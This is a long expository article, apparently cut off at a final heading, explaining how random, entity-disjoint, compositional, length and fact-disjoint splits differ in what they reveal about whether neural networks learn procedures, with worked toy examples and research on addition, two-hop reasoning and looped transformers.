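# How the choice of held-out split changes what can be concluded about learned algorithms

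## What a held-out test can say about a learned procedure

Machine learning adjusts the internal numbers of a program, the model, until its answers fit a collection of examples called the training set. To find out whether the model can do more than repeat its training answers, researchers keep other examples aside as a test set and score the model on them after training. The division of examples into these two sets is called the split. The split is usually random, so both sets come from the same source in the same proportions, and the test inputs are then called in-distribution. An input is out-of-distribution when it comes from a source that differs from the training source, for example one with longer sentences or unfamiliar names.

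People often take a good test score as evidence for a stronger claim, that the model has learned to add, to parse, or to find a path through a graph. This is a claim about a procedure, a rule the model applies that gives correct answers on every input of a stated class, including inputs unlike those in training. A model that adds correctly only up to five digits has not learned to add in this sense. Unless the class is small enough to test in full, a claim about a procedure includes inputs that nobody has tested.

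### Many rules fit the same examples

For example, a toy robot might have a language of 24 commands. Each command has one of four verbs (walk, run, look, jump) and one of three directions (left, right, back), and half of the commands end in "twice". The correct answer is a turn followed by the verb's action, with the whole sequence repeated if the command ends in "twice". "Jump left" gives LEFT JUMP, and "jump left twice" gives LEFT JUMP LEFT JUMP. An answer counts only if the whole sequence is correct, a scoring method called exact match.

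Suppose a model is trained on 19 of the commands and tested on the other five. With seven different actions, there are 2,800 possible answers of one to four actions. So 2,800⁵ functions, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷, get all 19 training commands right and differ only on the held-out five. One of them is the intended function, but all of them fit the training set equally well. Which one the model learns depends on its architecture, its training process and its random initial weights.

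D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. A random test set may not distinguish between these models. The paper compares this to a set of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many equally good solutions. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, they retrained the same pipeline and varied only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models scored similarly on the ordinary test but differently on stress tests, which are inputs built to probe one expectation about behaviour.

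The clearest demonstration comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which trained 270 small transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) to accept or reject strings of brackets. For a string of length n, o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols. A counting rule accepts the string if o(n) = c(n). A nesting rule also requires that o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before its partner has opened. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and all 270 models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind.

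The researchers then tried 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree, such as "))((". Sixty-six models accepted all of them, as the counting rule would. Twenty-eight mostly matched the nesting rule, rejecting at least 90 percent, though only three rejected all. Another 18 followed a rule that nobody had anticipated and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. That rule gets half of the negative training examples wrong, so these models must have used something else on familiar strings and applied this rule only to unfamiliar ones.

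The 99 percent score was accurate, but it did not show which rule a model had learned. A held-out split is informative about a procedure only if that procedure and the simplest other rule that fits the training set give different answers on the held-out examples. If that other rule also passes an easy test, it is called a shortcut.

### Four ways to hold out part of a small language

The robot language is small enough to work this out by hand. Suppose that four rivals compete with the intended procedure:

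- The lookup table stores pairs of commands and answers, with no rule connecting them.
- The block learner treats "jump left" as a single block with its own stored answer. Its only rule is that "twice" doubles a block.
- The swap learner answers a new command by changing one word in a known command of the same length. It exchanges two words only if both have filled the same gap in training, as "walk" and "jump" do in "walk right" and "jump right".
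- The capped learner follows the intended procedure but breaks off at the length of the longest answer in its training set.

Holding out five random commands gives an instance-level split, in which the parts of a test example usually all occur in training. The lookup table fails because it has no entry for any of the five, so passing even this split rules out pure memorization. The swap learner and the capped learner pass whichever five are held out. The block learner gets "jump left twice" right as long as "jump left" stayed in training, and vice versa. It gets a perfect score in about 60 percent of draws, and its average score is 83 percent. A perfect score on one random draw therefore favours the procedure over the block learner by odds of about 1.7 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

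Holding out all six commands with "jump" gives an entity-disjoint split, in which the words, people or objects in the test examples do not occur in the task's training examples. No learner could pass this test, because nothing in training gives the meaning of "jump". Adding one training example, "jump" by itself with the answer JUMP, fixes this. "Jump" then occurs in training, but only by itself. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, did the same in SCAN, a larger command language of the same kind. With the added example, the capped learner passes. The block learner still fails because it has no block to use, and the swap learner fails because "jump" has never shared a gap with another verb.

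A compositional split holds out a combination whose parts have all occurred in training. In this case, it holds out the two commands that combine "jump" and "left" but keeps "jump right" and "walk left" in the training set. The block learner scores zero every time, compared with 83 percent on the random draw. The swap learner handles the held-out combination by turning "walk left" into "jump left".

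The remaining 12 commands, those with "twice", can be held out as a length split, which trains on short problems and tests on longer ones. Training again needs a few extra examples to introduce the missing word, such as "walk" and "walk twice" with the answers WALK and WALK WALK. No training answer then has more than two actions, while every test answer needs four. The capped learner stops halfway through each answer, and the swap learner has no three-word training command to alter. But the block learner, which failed on "jump left", gets all 12 right because it has stored every block and can double it.

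| Learner | 5 random commands | All 6 with "jump" | The 2 with "jump" and "left" | All 12 with "twice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended procedure | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Lookup table | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Block learner | 83% on average | fails | fails | passes |
| Swap learner | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Capped learner | passes | passes | passes | fails |

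The block learner shows that we can't rank the splits from easy to hard and assume that a pass on a hard one covers the easier ones. Two separate tests, one without "jump" and one without "twice", would together exclude all four rivals, but not a fifth that nobody had thought of, like the first-bracket rule.

Published benchmarks disagree in much the same way. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) ranked six modelling approaches on 18 splits of four datasets that other researchers use to study how models handle combinations. Agreement between two splits averaged 0.22, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Retraining the same approaches on the same split gave 0.76, so chance in training explains only part of the disagreement. Of 153 pairs of splits, 10 agreed closely. Two splits of the same dataset were more likely to agree than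 two splits built on the same idea of what a new combination is, which suggests that the scores depend a good deal on the data and less than one would hope on the ability being tested.

### Where the question comes from

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that neural networks of the kind then in fashion could not be models of the mind. Their main exhibit was systematicity: the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" and is at a loss with "the girl loves John". A learner who memorises a phrase book could easily end up in that position, because one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. They kept systematicity apart from productivity, the capacity for an unlimited number of sentences, since an opponent can always deny that finite creatures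 have one. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, turned these ideas into separate tests. For systematicity the model must combine parts that never occurred together in training, and for productivity it must handle sequences longer than any in training. Substitutivity is a different matter: the answer should stay the same when a synonym replaces a word. (They added localism, whether a model works out the parts of an expression before the whole, and overgeneralisation, whether it applies a rule even to the exceptions in its training set.)

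Hupkes and her co-workers built an artificial language of string-editing commands in which a high score on an ordinary test should require recombining functions. Their transformer scored 92 percent on such a test. With four pairs of functions held out, it scored 72 percent, a drop that surprised them. After training on commands with at most eight functions, it scored 50 percent on commands with nine or more. One explanation they offer for the drop to 72 percent is that the model had learned frequent pairs of functions as single chunks, which would make it a block learner.

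A held-out test measures behaviour, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the difference with a language of only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. Anyone who uses a list of all four behaves with perfect systematicity, but the list doesn't explain why every speaker should have all four sentences and never just three.

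Goodale and Mascarenhas also show how misleading a handful of test items can be, even about a network's behaviour. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented a small network that reads a few examples from an invented language of colour words and then interprets a new string. They described it as perfectly systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave it 100 further strings from the same grammar. It got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours and 25 right under none. It could learn a word that meant "repeat this n times" for n from 2 to 8, the range in its training, but not for 1 or 9.

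*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) is more favourable to networks, and finds that the gap between them and people in handling combinations remains but is "smaller than ever before". Both assessments may well be right. A narrowing average gap is encouraging for networks as a group, but it is only weak evidence about whether a particular network has a rule that holds for a whole class of inputs.

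### An order of work

Tests of this kind were already numerous when *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) sorted 619 experiments from 449 papers by features such as the type of generalisation and the shift between training and test data. With so many splits available, it is safer to work out what a score would mean before choosing a split than to interpret the score afterwards.

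1. State the claim, and put the class of inputs into it. "The model understands 'jump'" is too vague to fail. "The model gives the right actions for any verb it knows, in any direction, once or twice" can fail. D'Amour and colleagues use the word contract for an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test can falsify.

2. Name the rival. This takes some imagination, and psychologists have had more practice at it. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, recall a task in which an animal sees two matching shapes and has to choose another matching pair. Researchers took success as a sign that the animal grasped "same" and "different", until others showed that some animals were responding only to how much variety a set of items contained.

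3. Choose the unit to hold out (an example, a word, a combination, a length) so that the rival gives wrong answers there, and write down the score that the rival would get. For the block learner that was 83 percent on random commands and zero on "jump left".

4. Check that the held-out part is new to the model. In the robot language a glance at the list is enough. For a large model trained on a great mass of text it can be impossible, and Vegner and colleagues suggest that the strongest claims may have to stay with models that researchers train themselves.

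5. Check that the test is fair, in the sense that a learner with the intended procedure could pass it. Without the extra example that gives the meaning of "jump", every learner scores zero on the six "jump" commands, and so would a person.

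## Holding out random examples

Most published test scores come from an instance-level split, because researchers can make one without knowing the task's structure. Passing such a test rules out a pure lookup table, but the block learner still averaged 83 percent on randomly held-out robot commands, even though that language has only 24 commands. Larger datasets usually make the test easier for rivals like the block learner, because each part appears in many more training examples.

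### Adding by stitching

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, uses all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, counting 49 + 7 and 7 + 49 separately. Shorter numbers have leading zeros, as in 49+07=056.

School addition goes column by column. Each step takes two digits and the carry from the column to the right, and produces a digit of the answer and a new carry. Shintani calls this a local digit transition and writes it as

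(d_a, d_b, c_in) → (d_out, c_out).

The tens column of 49 + 07, for example, uses (4, 0, 1) → (5, 0). With ten options for each digit and two for the carry, there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 transitions. Shintani's baseline program collects the transitions that occur in the training sums and combines them to answer a new sum, so it fails if the sum needs a transition it hasn't collected.

On a random split, with 8,000 sums for training and 2,000 for testing, the baseline scores 1.000 because the training set almost certainly contains every transition. The rarest transitions are those with an incoming carry. For example, (4, 0, 1) occurs only when the tens digits are 4 and 0 and the units digits add up to at least 10. Of the 100 pairs of units digits, 45 do, so 45 sums contain this transition. It is missing from training only if all 45 land in the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2⁴⁵,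 or 3.5 × 10⁻³². There are 100 such transitions and the rest are more common, so the chance that any is missing is below 4 in 10³⁰. Even with 2,000 sums for training and 8,000 for testing, the training set would contain every transition in more than 99 percent of draws.

Memorization can also score well on the random split. A lookup table that ignores the order of the two numbers can answer 49 + 7 if 7 + 49 is in the training set. This happens about four times in five, so the table would score about 79 percent. A model has to score clearly higher than that before its result is evidence against this kind of memorization.

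Shintani also ran the baseline on splits that remove particular structure from the training set, and then allowed it to swap the order of the numbers:

| What the test set holds out | Baseline | Baseline with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the sums | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Certain pairs of units digits | 0.000 | 0.850 |
| Certain tens digits with a certain carry | 0.000 | 0.701 |
| Sustained carrying | 0.000 | 0.000 |
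| One order of the two numbers | 0.091 | 1.000 |

Swapping is no help with sustained carrying, because 58 + 67 carries in the same places as 67 + 58.

The 0.091 in the last row shows that the baseline keeps separate rules for the two columns, 100 for units and another 200 for tens. In that row's split, the first number is never larger than the second in training and always larger in the test. The tens digits are equal in 450 of the 4,950 test sums, and a baseline with separate rules can answer only those, which gives 450/4,950, or 0.091. With a single set of rules for both columns, the baseline would also have passed the units-pair split, since a missing "7 and 8" among the units would still occur among the tens. The units-pair split is therefore a fair test, because a learner that treats all columns alike can pass it.

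Stitching is a real procedure for two-digit addition, because the baseline gets all 10,000 sums right when it has all its rules. But stitching has no rules for a hundreds column, and a random split of two-digit sums can't distinguish it from a learner that can add numbers of any length.

### The same sums in a wider layout

Shintani's main experiments use very small transformers. The first has one layer and trains on all 10,000 sums, so its average score of 0.920 over five runs measures fit to the training set, not performance on held-out sums. When Shintani gave it the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, so that 49+07=056 became 049+007=0056, the score fell to 0.0008.

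The model had learned a separate label for each position in the string. The third character is always a plus sign in the two-digit layout, but in the wider layout it is the units digit of the first number. The last three characters of the wider layout also lie beyond the end of any two-digit training string. Rules tied to position therefore give the model little help with wider strings.

Models using any of four other position encodings, including one that gives digits of equal place value the same label, also scored below 0.001 on the wider layout. Adding the wider versions of all 10,000 sums to the training data raised the score to only 0.443, even though the model had then trained on the same strings used in the test.

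This is largely a failure to read the input rather than to add, since the model had untrained positions. But a user who hears that a model "can add" would hardly expect an extra zero to matter. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that did pass a held-out test. A small transformer solved unseen single-digit problems such as 5 + 7 perfectly, but scored 0 percent on addition and 4.75 percent on subtraction with numbers from 0 to 19.

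Shintani next started from a model trained on both layouts and moved on to adding numbers with nonzero hundreds digits. The model still got almost none of these sums right. In all its training sums, the hundreds digit of the answer was 1 if the tens column carried and 0 otherwise. That rule fits the whole training set but gives 0 instead of 5 for 241 + 320. The model's output scores strongly favoured the digit given by this shortcut. Adding examples aimed at the hundreds digit reversed the preference, but adding the same amount of duplicated old data did not.

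After this repair, the top two digits were right in 69 percent of the sums without a carry into the hundreds, but the lower two digits were also right in only 5 percent of those cases. Shintani then started from a model with its carries repaired and compared several kinds of further training data. On the same type of sum, exact match was 31 percent with a control set, 33 percent with examples that taught only the upper digits, 40 percent with examples that taught only the lower digits, and 54 percent with examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones.

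When a slightly larger, two-layer model still got a sum wrong but had the top digits right, the tens digit was nearly always the only one wrong. That digit tended to be too low when there was no carry into the hundreds and too high when there was one. A final set of targeted examples raised the score on the hardest sums, those that carry into the thousands, from 0.664 to 0.822.

Shintani describes this as a failure in stages. The order of the stages may partly reflect the experimental design, because each repair started from a model that already had the previous one. The networks are also tiny, so these errors may not carry over to larger models. But the first two failures are clear from the data. The training set contained every transition needed for three-digit sums, yet the models did not apply them in a new place.

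### Which new inputs are within reach

Shintani's baseline has columns and carries built in, whereas a neural network gets only strings of symbols and must learn from examples which pieces are interchangeable. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define the limits of what a learner can achieve this way in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*.

Take a learner that sees three-word questions, such as "Ann, mother, city", and their answers. The first two words pick out a person and the third asks for a fact about that person. As a formula, the answer is f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where f₁ finds the person and f₂ looks up the fact. This is called a two-hop task. Suppose that Ann's mother, Ben's boss and Eve's aunt are all the same woman, although no question or answer ever names her, and that Finn's uncle is someone else. The training set has nine answers:

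| | City | Job | Pet | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's mother | Rome | nurse | cat | ? |
| Ben's boss | Rome | nurse | ? | ? |
| Eve's aunt | ? | ? | cat | piano |
| Finn's uncle | ? | ? | dog | drums |

Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training set and have the same answer in every context they share. "Ann's mother" and "Ben's boss" share two contexts, city and job, and agree in both, so they are 2-equivalent. "Ann's mother" and "Eve's aunt" share only the pet context and agree in it, so they are 1-equivalent. "Finn's uncle" has a different pet from both, so it is equivalent to neither.

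The substitution graph has a point for every possible question. A line joins two questions if swapping equivalent fragments turns one into the other. The k-coverage of a training set consists of every question that can be reached from a training question by swapping only fragments that are at least k-equivalent.

The question "What instrument does Ben's boss play?" is not in the training set. Replacing "Ben's boss" with "Ann's mother" gives another question that isn't in the training set, but then replacing "Ann's mother" with "Eve's aunt" gives one that is, and its answer is piano. Both swaps are allowed at k = 1, and five of the seven missing answers are within 1-coverage. Only one of those five, the pet of Ben's boss, is within 2-coverage. The city and job of Finn's uncle are outside coverage for every k, so swaps can't produce them.

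Requiring a second shared context can prevent the learner from confusing two people. Suppose the training set also included the fact that Finn's uncle is a nurse. Job would then be the only context he shares with Ben's boss, who is also a nurse. At k = 1, the learner would treat them as the same person and could place Finn's uncle in Rome.

Coverage depends only on the training data and the task, so researchers can compute it before training. It also explains why random splits of addition are so easy. In 43 + 28, a learner can replace the units digits 3 and 8 with 4 and 7 without changing the answer. If 80 percent of all sums are in the training set, it will contain both versions of the sum for about 64 of the 100 possible pairs of tens digits, which gives the learner a great deal of evidence for this one swap.

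Chang and colleagues tested the idea with much less training data. They trained a model with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, from random initial weights on a two-hop task with 50 symbols. Both f₁ and f₂ were random tables, so the model could not exploit regularities such as a + b = b + a. The researchers made 70 percent of the entries in each table available for training, which allowed about 61,000 combinations, and used 10,000 of them. One test set had new combinations of entries that had each occurred in training, while every example in the other needed at least one entry that had not.

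Accuracy on a new combination rose with the highest k at which it was covered. Combinations with few supporting contexts improved late and still lagged after long training, while those with more became accurate much sooner. Accuracy on combinations outside coverage stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training lasted.

A single shared context was not enough in practice. With 5,000 training examples, every new combination of familiar entries was within 1-coverage, but the model needed about 20,000 to get nearly all of them right within the usual training time. The number of examples required grew roughly as the number of symbols to the power 2.26, so doubling the symbols required nearly five times as much data. This exponent is within the range of 2 to 2.5 that the researchers derived mathematically for a learner confined to coverage. A model about 16 times larger, with 1.5 billion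 parameters, had almost the same exponent.

So the score on a random split averages over test examples with very different amounts of support. If most of them have plenty of support, the average can be high while the model fails on rare combinations. For tasks small enough to compute coverage, it makes sense to report accuracy separately for each k.

Even a near-perfect score can come from an unintended procedure. In another task, the second symbol affected the answer twice, once through f₁ and once directly through f₂, so two fragments with the same intermediate result were interchangeable only if their second symbols also matched. GPT-2 failed to master this task under ordinary training, even with 50,000 of the 61,000 combinations. After 36,000 passes through the data, it scored 96 percent on new combinations. The researchers found no common representation of the intermediate result in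 its internal activations. The model had formed separate representations for different values of the second symbol, so it was not using the two-step procedure that generated the data.

Success outside coverage requires something other than swapping. Chang and colleagues give two possibilities: a general property of an operation, such as a + b = b + a, or the reuse of one operation in several places, as when a learner applies the same rules to every column. Either would have helped with Shintani's units-pair split. (A test example can also be less new than it looks, if a different sequence of operations from the training set computes the same function.)

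### The dispute over random splits

Language-processing researchers had already argued about random splits on practical grounds. Many of their benchmarks come with a standard split, a fixed division of the data that everyone uses so that scores are comparable. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, suspected that years of competition on one test set had produced systems that were good at that test set in particular. They retrained six part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. On the standard split, the taggers ranked as published, and the difference between every pair was statistically significant. But one tagger that was significantly better than its rival on the standard split was significantly better on only one of 20 random splits, and worse on two. They concluded that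 researchers should compare systems on several random splits.

Scores were also slightly higher on the random splits. In the standard split, "asbestos" occurs 15 times in a single training document and once in the test set. Shuffling individual sentences spreads such a document over both sets, which makes the test words more familiar to the model.

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that this is a serious problem. For seven language tasks, they compared scores on random splits with scores on new text of the same kind, such as articles from another news agency or headlines from a later year. Random splits overestimated performance on the new text in all seven tasks. In one task, a classifier had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. It made 81 percent fewer errors than random guessing on the random splits, but only 45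 percent fewer on new text. Testing on sentences longer than any in training gave more realistic estimates on average, though these were still too high on five of the seven tasks.

Random splits can change which of two systems scores better, because they don't always overestimate both by the same amount. Søgaard and colleagues found that removing the final layer of a tagger lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised its score on new text from 0.927 to 0.930. This matters even if, as Gorman and Bedrick could answer, the aim is to learn which system is better, not how good it is in absolute terms.

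*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) trained 112 configurations of a model for sensor data. The median precision was 0.992 on a random split, 0.797 on devices absent from training and 0.532 on people absent from training. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, those with higher random-split scores tended to do worse on both unseen devices and unseen people, and choosing the one with the best random-split score would have been worse than choosing one at random.

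*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) reviewed the exchange and found that the existing evidence did not settle which way of splitting leads to models that generalize better. Søgaard and his co-workers have the stronger case on the narrower question of how well a model will do on new text. Gorman and Bedrick are still right that a single fixed test set is a poor basis for a ranking, and using several random splits is an easy way to check whether a small difference is due to chance.

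### What a pass supports

A random split has an advantage over every other kind because ordinary sampling theory applies to it. If a model gets all 2,000 randomly held-out examples right, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on further examples from the same source is below 0.15 percent. This bound holds whatever procedure the model uses, and it is enough for many practical purposes. For example, a company that sorts its own invoices, in a format that never changes, has little reason to care whether the model could read another company's.

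The guarantee covers only new examples from the same source. Next year's headlines come from a slightly different source, and so does a sum with an extra zero. The sensor study therefore reports its random-split result only as an upper bound on the precision achievable with the given data. A perfect score on 2,000 held-out sums supports the claim that a model can add numbers up to 99 in the layout it was trained on. A claim about three-digit numbers, or about the same numbers written differently, needs a test that includes them.

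## Holding out entities and facts

A stricter method than splitting examples at random is to choose certain people, words or objects and keep them out of the training examples. Researchers then report results on "unseen entities", but the phrase can mean at least three things. Suppose a training set has single facts, such as "Ann's mother is Mary" and "Mary lives in Rome". It also has two-hop questions, such as "Where does Ann's mother live?" Mary could be unseen in any of these senses:

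- Absent: her name occurs nowhere in training.
- Isolated: she occurs in single facts, but no two-hop question in training involves her.
- Partly combined: some two-hop questions in training involve her, for example one about the job of Ann's mother, but none uses the fact that she lives in Rome.

If Ann's mother, Mary, is absent from the training data, there is no way to work out where Ann's mother lives, so a low score is not evidence that the model failed to learn a procedure. The test is fair if Mary's identity doesn't matter, as in a path-finding problem that lists every connection and uses names only as labels. It is also fair if something else supplies her properties. In SCAN, an extra training example gives the meaning of "jump", so the word does appear in training, but only on its own.

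The last sense describes a fact-disjoint split, in which entities recur but training never combines the tested facts with others. This split is easy to confuse with one that separates entities, as in the best-known experiment on two-hop questions.

### Two-hop questions about 2,000 entities

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses a randomly generated world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 facts, each linking it to a random entity by a different relation, for a total of 40,000. All of these facts appear individually in training, but only a random 95% also appear in two-hop training questions. Here, "combined facts" means those 38,000, and "isolated facts" means the other 2,000.

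The combined facts can form about 38,000 × 19 = 722,000 two-hop questions. In the main experiment, the training set had 7.2 questions per combined fact, or 273,600 in total. One test used questions from the rest of the 722,000. The other used questions in which both facts were isolated, and there are only about 2,000 of those.

The model was an eight-layer transformer with GPT-2's design, trained from random initial weights. It had to give the final answer immediately, without first writing down the bridge, the entity that links the two facts (Mary, in the example).

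After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99 percent of the training set right. Until then, its accuracy on new questions from combined facts had never exceeded 9.2 percent. With further training, this accuracy approached 100 percent after around 50 times as many steps. Generalization that comes long after a model has fitted its training set is called grokking. Accuracy on questions from isolated facts was still zero after 2 million steps, and neither a larger model nor a larger world changed this.

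Unfamiliar entities can't explain the zero accuracy. An entity would be missing from the first position of every training question only if all 20 of its facts were isolated, which has probability 0.05²⁰, about 1 in 10²⁶. The entities in the failed questions therefore also appear in questions the model answers correctly.

Coverage does distinguish the two tests. It includes nearly all the new questions built from combined facts, because several phrases usually lead to the same bridge, but none of those built from isolated facts, which never occur in two-hop training questions.

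### Why the position of a fact matters

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues decoded the model's activations after each layer and replaced individual ones to see which affected the answer. After grokking, the first five layers look up the first fact and produce the bridge. The last three then use the bridge and the second relation to look up the second fact. Each layer has its own weights, so the model needs a copy of the second fact in its upper layers even if the lower layers already have one.

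This explains the late success on combined facts. A model that memorizes must store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, a total of 313,600 items. The two-step method needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores fewer items. Strengthening this penalty made grokking faster, as the explanation predicts. Raising the number of training questions per fact also made it faster. At 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7 percent on new questions before it had finished fitting the training set.

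The failure on isolated facts has the same cause. No training question uses an isolated fact in the second step, so nothing in training pushes the model to store these facts in the upper layers. The model still found the right bridge in these questions, but it couldn't complete the second step.

If this is right, a model should be able to use an isolated fact in the first position. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the two positions separately. Their model could use isolated facts in the first position after longer training, but never in the second. They also removed some of the combined facts only from the second position in training questions. The model then failed on test questions that needed those facts second, and its performance on other questions did not change.

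When a model is trained on single facts, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only need to pass it on, so the upper layers don't learn to look anything up. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by preventing the last three layers from reading the earlier words. This had little effect on accuracy for single facts, but accuracy on two-hop questions dropped to nearly zero.

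### Comparisons do transfer

The same architecture can pass a fact-disjoint test on a different task. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities 20 attributes each, such as age, and asked the model to compare two entities. For age, the answer was "younger", "contemporary" or "older". They divided the facts 90 to 10, again included every individual fact in training, and built training comparisons only from the larger group. The model grokked as before, but this time it also learned to compare entities using facts from the smaller group.

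Comparison differs because neither look-up depends on the other's result. To compare Ann's age with Ben's, the model can look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers, then compare them in its upper layers. One copy of each fact in the lower layers is therefore enough, and training on the fact alone already stores it there.

Neither result supports a general claim about whether transformers can apply a rule to isolated facts. The test task has to have the same structure as the task in the claim, including whether one step depends on the result of another.

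### Is the rule missing, or only the fact?

A reasonable objection is that the model may have the rule despite the two-hop failure. Its upper layers apply the second step correctly to facts stored there, but they may be unable to reach any facts stored elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly. They trained a standard model for 3.5 million steps, then trained its last three layers on the isolated facts, presented as internal activations instead of words. They alternated this with ordinary training to preserve what the model had learned. Although none of the added examples was a two-hop question, accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact rose substantially after only 7,750 further steps, so the upper layers could use the facts once they had access to them.

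A looped transformer solves the access problem because it runs the input through the same layers more than once, so a fact learned once is available in every pass. Wang and colleagues had already found that a model whose lower and upper halves shared weights could learn to answer questions from isolated facts, though slowly. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, used the same 95 to 5 split with a block of four layers. Models that ran the block once failed completely on isolated facts, while models that ran it two or more times learned to combine them, but only after they had reached nearly perfect accuracy on new questions from combined facts.

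Zhang and colleagues' results show which position causes the trouble and how much looping helps:

| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | over 80% | 97% |
| Combined | Isolated | near 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | near 0% | 84% |

In another set of runs in the same paper, the looped model scored lower, at about 80 percent with only the first fact isolated and 60 percent with both isolated. A test that uses only the last row can't show that the standard model handles an isolated first fact well, so reporting all four rows is more informative.

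Even a standard transformer can pass if the training data changes. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained the model on each fact a second time, with a placeholder in front that moved the fact to the position it would have as the second step of a question. In a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations, the model then learned to answer all the questions from isolated facts. This failed when only the isolated facts were repeated in the new format. The combined facts had to be repeated too, perhaps because they connect the new format to the two-hop questions that the model can already answer. In a world as large as Wang and colleagues', the model improved more slowly and had not reached full accuracy when training ended.

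The objection is therefore largely right about the cause. But the standard model still lacks a procedure for combining arbitrary pairs of facts it knows. It succeeds only on questions whose second fact was already used as a second fact in training. Whether the rule is missing or the fact is out of reach matters to someone repairing the model, but a person relying on its answers gets the same wrong answer either way.

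### Two worlds with no entities in common

If storage were the only problem, a looped model should be able to combine any facts it has learned. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with two worlds that share 50 relations but no entities. Each world has 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The training data included all 10,000 single facts, plus 10,000 two-hop questions about the first world only. The second world's entities are therefore isolated, meaning that the model has learned every fact about them but has not been trained on any two-hop question that involves them.

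An ordinary looped transformer got 71.1 percent of new questions right in the first world and only 8.3 percent in the second. Storage can't explain this gap, because the model could recall every fact in a single pass, and after the first pass of a two-hop question it gave the correct bridge a probability of almost 1 in both worlds.

The remaining problem was the form in which the bridge reached the second pass. A transformer represents each input word as a vector, a list of numbers. The model had learned to look up facts from the input vector for "Mary", but the first pass produced a rather different vector from which "Mary" could still be decoded. The similarity between the two vectors averaged 0.33 in the first world and 0.27 in the second, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

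Fu and colleagues corrected this without retraining. Between the two passes, they decoded the most likely bridge and mixed its word vector into the activation at that position. A weight of 0.1 on the word vector raised accuracy in the second world from 8.3 to 25.9 percent, and a weight of about 0.5 brought accuracy close to 100 percent in both worlds. The model had evidently learned a second step that worked for the new entities, but it couldn't use its own intermediate result as input to that step.

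DiscoLoop is a looped architecture with this correction built in. After each pass except the last, it converts its predictions back into word vectors and adds them to the activations. It reached near-perfect accuracy in both worlds, while a standard transformer scored about zero in the second. On a version of the task written in English sentences, DiscoLoop scored around 95 percent in the second world.

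The ordinary looped model scored 8.3 percent, compared with the 84 percent that Zhang and colleagues reported. This gap doesn't show that new entities are much harder than new facts, because Fu and colleagues also used far fewer training questions, two per combined fact instead of 7.2. A fair comparison would keep that ratio constant and change only the split.

DiscoLoop's success also depends on the training setup. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) rewrote the same two-world task as short sentences and trained small models on it. DiscoLoop, an ordinary looped transformer and a standard transformer all scored at most 1.2 percent in the second world. They also scored below 32 percent on new questions in the first world, so they had trouble even with familiar entities.

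Zhang and Chen then designed looped models that pass the bridge to the second pass as a word vector in a separate channel. Two of the three variants answered nearly all second-world questions when training scored only the final answer of each sentence. When training scored the prediction of every word, as is normal for language models, the best variant's accuracy peaked at an average of 78 percent and then fell. Its final accuracy ranged from 14 to 86 percent across six runs. As accuracy fell, the model still recalled both facts it needed.

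Accuracy measured at one stage of training can therefore understate or overstate a model's later accuracy. Stopping Wang and colleagues' model at 14,000 steps would have missed its later success, and stopping Zhang and Chen's at its peak would have missed the decline. Published results of this kind should report accuracy throughout training and over several runs.

### Facts learned after the rule

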